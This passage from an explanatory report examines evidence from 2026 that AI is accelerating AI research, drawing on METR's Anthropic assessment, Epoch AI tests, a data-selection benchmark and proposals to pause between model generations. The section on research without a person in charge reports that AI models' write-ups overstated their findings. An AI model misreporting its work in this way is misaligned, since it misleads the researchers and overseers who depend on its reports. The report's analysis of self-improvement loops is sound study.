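The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's own data may understate its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so that including the others' scores obscures a real acceleration. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the models released only inside the company make a faster trend much harder to deny.

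### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research, because a company can also hire more people, buy more chips or discover a better technique. Epoch AI examined four public measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have invented that technique without help from AI.

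METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks factors besides AI probably played a part in late 2025. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it has no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the share.

If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is very close to the 1.66 that follows from Kwa's guess about researchers. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Kwa's figure describes an earlier quarter and both calculations rely on large guesses. With the lower estimate of 1.4 for the new pace and the same 80%, AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

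METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. This finding matters more for recursive self-improvement than the 1.9 estimate, which measures speed rather than autonomy.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

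Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on most of what matters, and they cannot repeat its calculation of the 80%. They have good reason to trust it, since METR disclosed the removals and revealed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic during or before the period in question. But METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes a company's removals.

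The private evidence has already changed one published conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

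The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In April, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling, but by early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The index has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether the company is above or below two.

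### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that researchers' work must have sped up far more than model improvement has. Suppose that growth in computing power and better software each used to add 5 points a year to a capability index. If the yearly total doubles from 10 to 20 points and computing power still adds 5, software has to add 15, three times as much as before. Improving software also requires experiments, which run on chips. If chips and labor matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress with the same chips takes nine times as much labor.

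Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas have already been found. That is close to the estimates staff gave in informal polls at Anthropic in October, which went as high as 12. METR gave those polls little weight because staff had answered without much thought.

The argument is useful, but its result depends heavily on the estimate of how much faster progress has become. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the total rises from 10 points to 14, and software has to add 9 of those points, or 1.8 times as much as before. That requires about 3.2 times as much labor. The tenfold figure therefore follows from the estimate that the pace of progress has doubled and can't serve as separate evidence for it.

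### Research without a person in charge

AI systems have done less well in tests of independent research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would raise it to 51.5 and Claude Fable 5's to 50.2.

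Both models' write-ups also overstated what they had found. A misleading report can do more damage than a weak result, which wastes one experiment, because it can send other researchers, human or AI, in the wrong direction for months. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

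Different baselines partly explain the contrast with the 97% in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic compared its agents with a week of work by two people. Epoch AI compared its models with a method that people already knew was successful, which a typical researcher might also fail to reinvent. Even so, a system that builds its own successor would need to find such methods regularly.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the experiment illustrates that agents can complete a project without reaching a conclusion that experts accept. Counts of code or finished tasks cannot measure this difference.

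### Can agents choose the training data?

Choosing data is one of the main human jobs in training a model. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do it for five subjects at once. An agent searches Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, and picks examples. A standard program fine-tunes a small model on them. The agent then sees the model's answers on a set of practice tests, revises its approach and tries again, for five rounds. Held-out tests measure whether the model has really improved.

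The best agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5, raised the held-out scores by an average of 2.3 points across three small models. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, raised them by 0.6 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a third agent lowered them by 0.3. The next table shows Claude Code's results on the held-out tests for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The middle column shows the round with the best average on the practice tests.

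| Subject | Before training (%) | Best practice round (%) | Last round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.3 | 61.0 | 58.7 |
| Science | 31.9 | 33.3 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 39.4 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| Finance | 24.5 | 24.5 | 22.7 |
| Code | 65.0 | 71.9 | 70.5 |

The model became better at code and medicine but worse at mathematics. On average, the best round scored 1.7 points above the starting model and the last round 0.7 points below it. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the best round of practice came before the last one, so an agent that always kept its newest model would often lose its improvement. A fixed rule that keeps the best version prevents this but doesn't make the later rounds productive.

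The largest gain, from 23.7% to 38.5% in medicine, was for a model that often failed to end its answers. As in Fan and colleagues' weight-editing experiment, some of the improvement may therefore come from finishing answers rather than from greater knowledge.

The choice of harness affected the results as much as the choice of language model. With the same model, different harnesses produced gains from 0.2 to 4.3 points. The agents were improving other, much smaller models, and people had set the subjects, the tools, the budget and most of the training procedure. The experiment covers one step in building a successor, and agents in 2026 are helpful but unreliable at that step.

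### What OpenAI means by "High"

In November 2026 OpenAI gave a "High" rating for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In the framework's 2025 version, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. A model can therefore meet the definition by assisting researchers, without improving itself.

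The next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research, which is much closer to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would consider it reached if an agent surpassed human research scientists, or if improvements that used to take a whole model generation arrived in a fifth of the time for several months in a row. A fivefold acceleration is far above METR's estimate for Anthropic. The High rating fits the other evidence from 2026 that AI does a great deal of engineering while people direct the research.

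### Could the loop close within a year?

Cotra and Mowshowitz both take METR's findings as a sign that AI progress could keep accelerating. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, better models will arrive sooner and speed up research further. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz says that fully recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

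The acceleration also surprised people who follow the field closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Forecasters who underestimated the speedup in 2026 may also underestimate it in 2027.

Both writers call the extrapolation naive, however. It assumes that a trend from one company over one year will continue through work that AI can't yet do. In the growth model, acceleration can fade if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough. Anthropic also withheld METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked for them or how close they might be.

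In 2026, people still choose the goals, write the tests and decide what to release. This is weak evidence about 2027, because Claude seems to be getting better at choosing the next step. A more useful sign would be an agent that repeatedly invents training methods as good as the best human ones. The 15% and 2% results suggest this was still some way off in October, at least for the models Epoch AI could test. There is already good evidence for a large acceleration with people in charge. A loop that runs without them within a year is possible, but research ability would have to improve much faster than these tests have shown.

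Better measurement may not settle the disagreement soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR could already say only that Mythos Preview handled software tasks that take a person "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to test the model on.

### From data to deployment

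AI now contributes to nearly every step in building a model, including work on the largest training systems. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. The engineer still decided what Claude should investigate and what it could access.

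| Step | What AI does in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Suggests next steps within a project | Choose the problems and the measure of success |
| Data | Finds and selects examples in experiments | Set the subjects, sources and budget |
| Code | Writes most of it at Anthropic | Direct the work and review changes |
| Experiments | Runs them, and designs some | Decide which are worth the chips and which results to trust |
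| Main training run | Finds and fixes faults | Decide what to train and when |
| Testing | Runs tests and grades many answers | Set the standard and judge doubtful cases |
| Release | Nothing decisive for major models | Decide whether customers or staff may use the model |

Some smaller updates have fewer human steps. Cursor, for example, can use its test suites to clear a new version of Composer within hours. Anthropic already uses automated code review, which also moves some of the checking to AI.

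Releasing a model inside the company matters even if customers never get it, because the model can immediately help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that the law require a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop its successor. The company could keep working with its older models in the meantime, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

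The effect of the wait would grow as research sped up. If each much stronger model takes 300 days to build, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most a fifth. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait triples the cycle to 90 days. However fast research became, a 60-day wait would allow at most six much stronger models a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. That would give people time to test each model before it was used to develop the next, but only if the rule also covered a series of small updates, as the Pentagon's directive does by comparing a changed weapon with the approved version.
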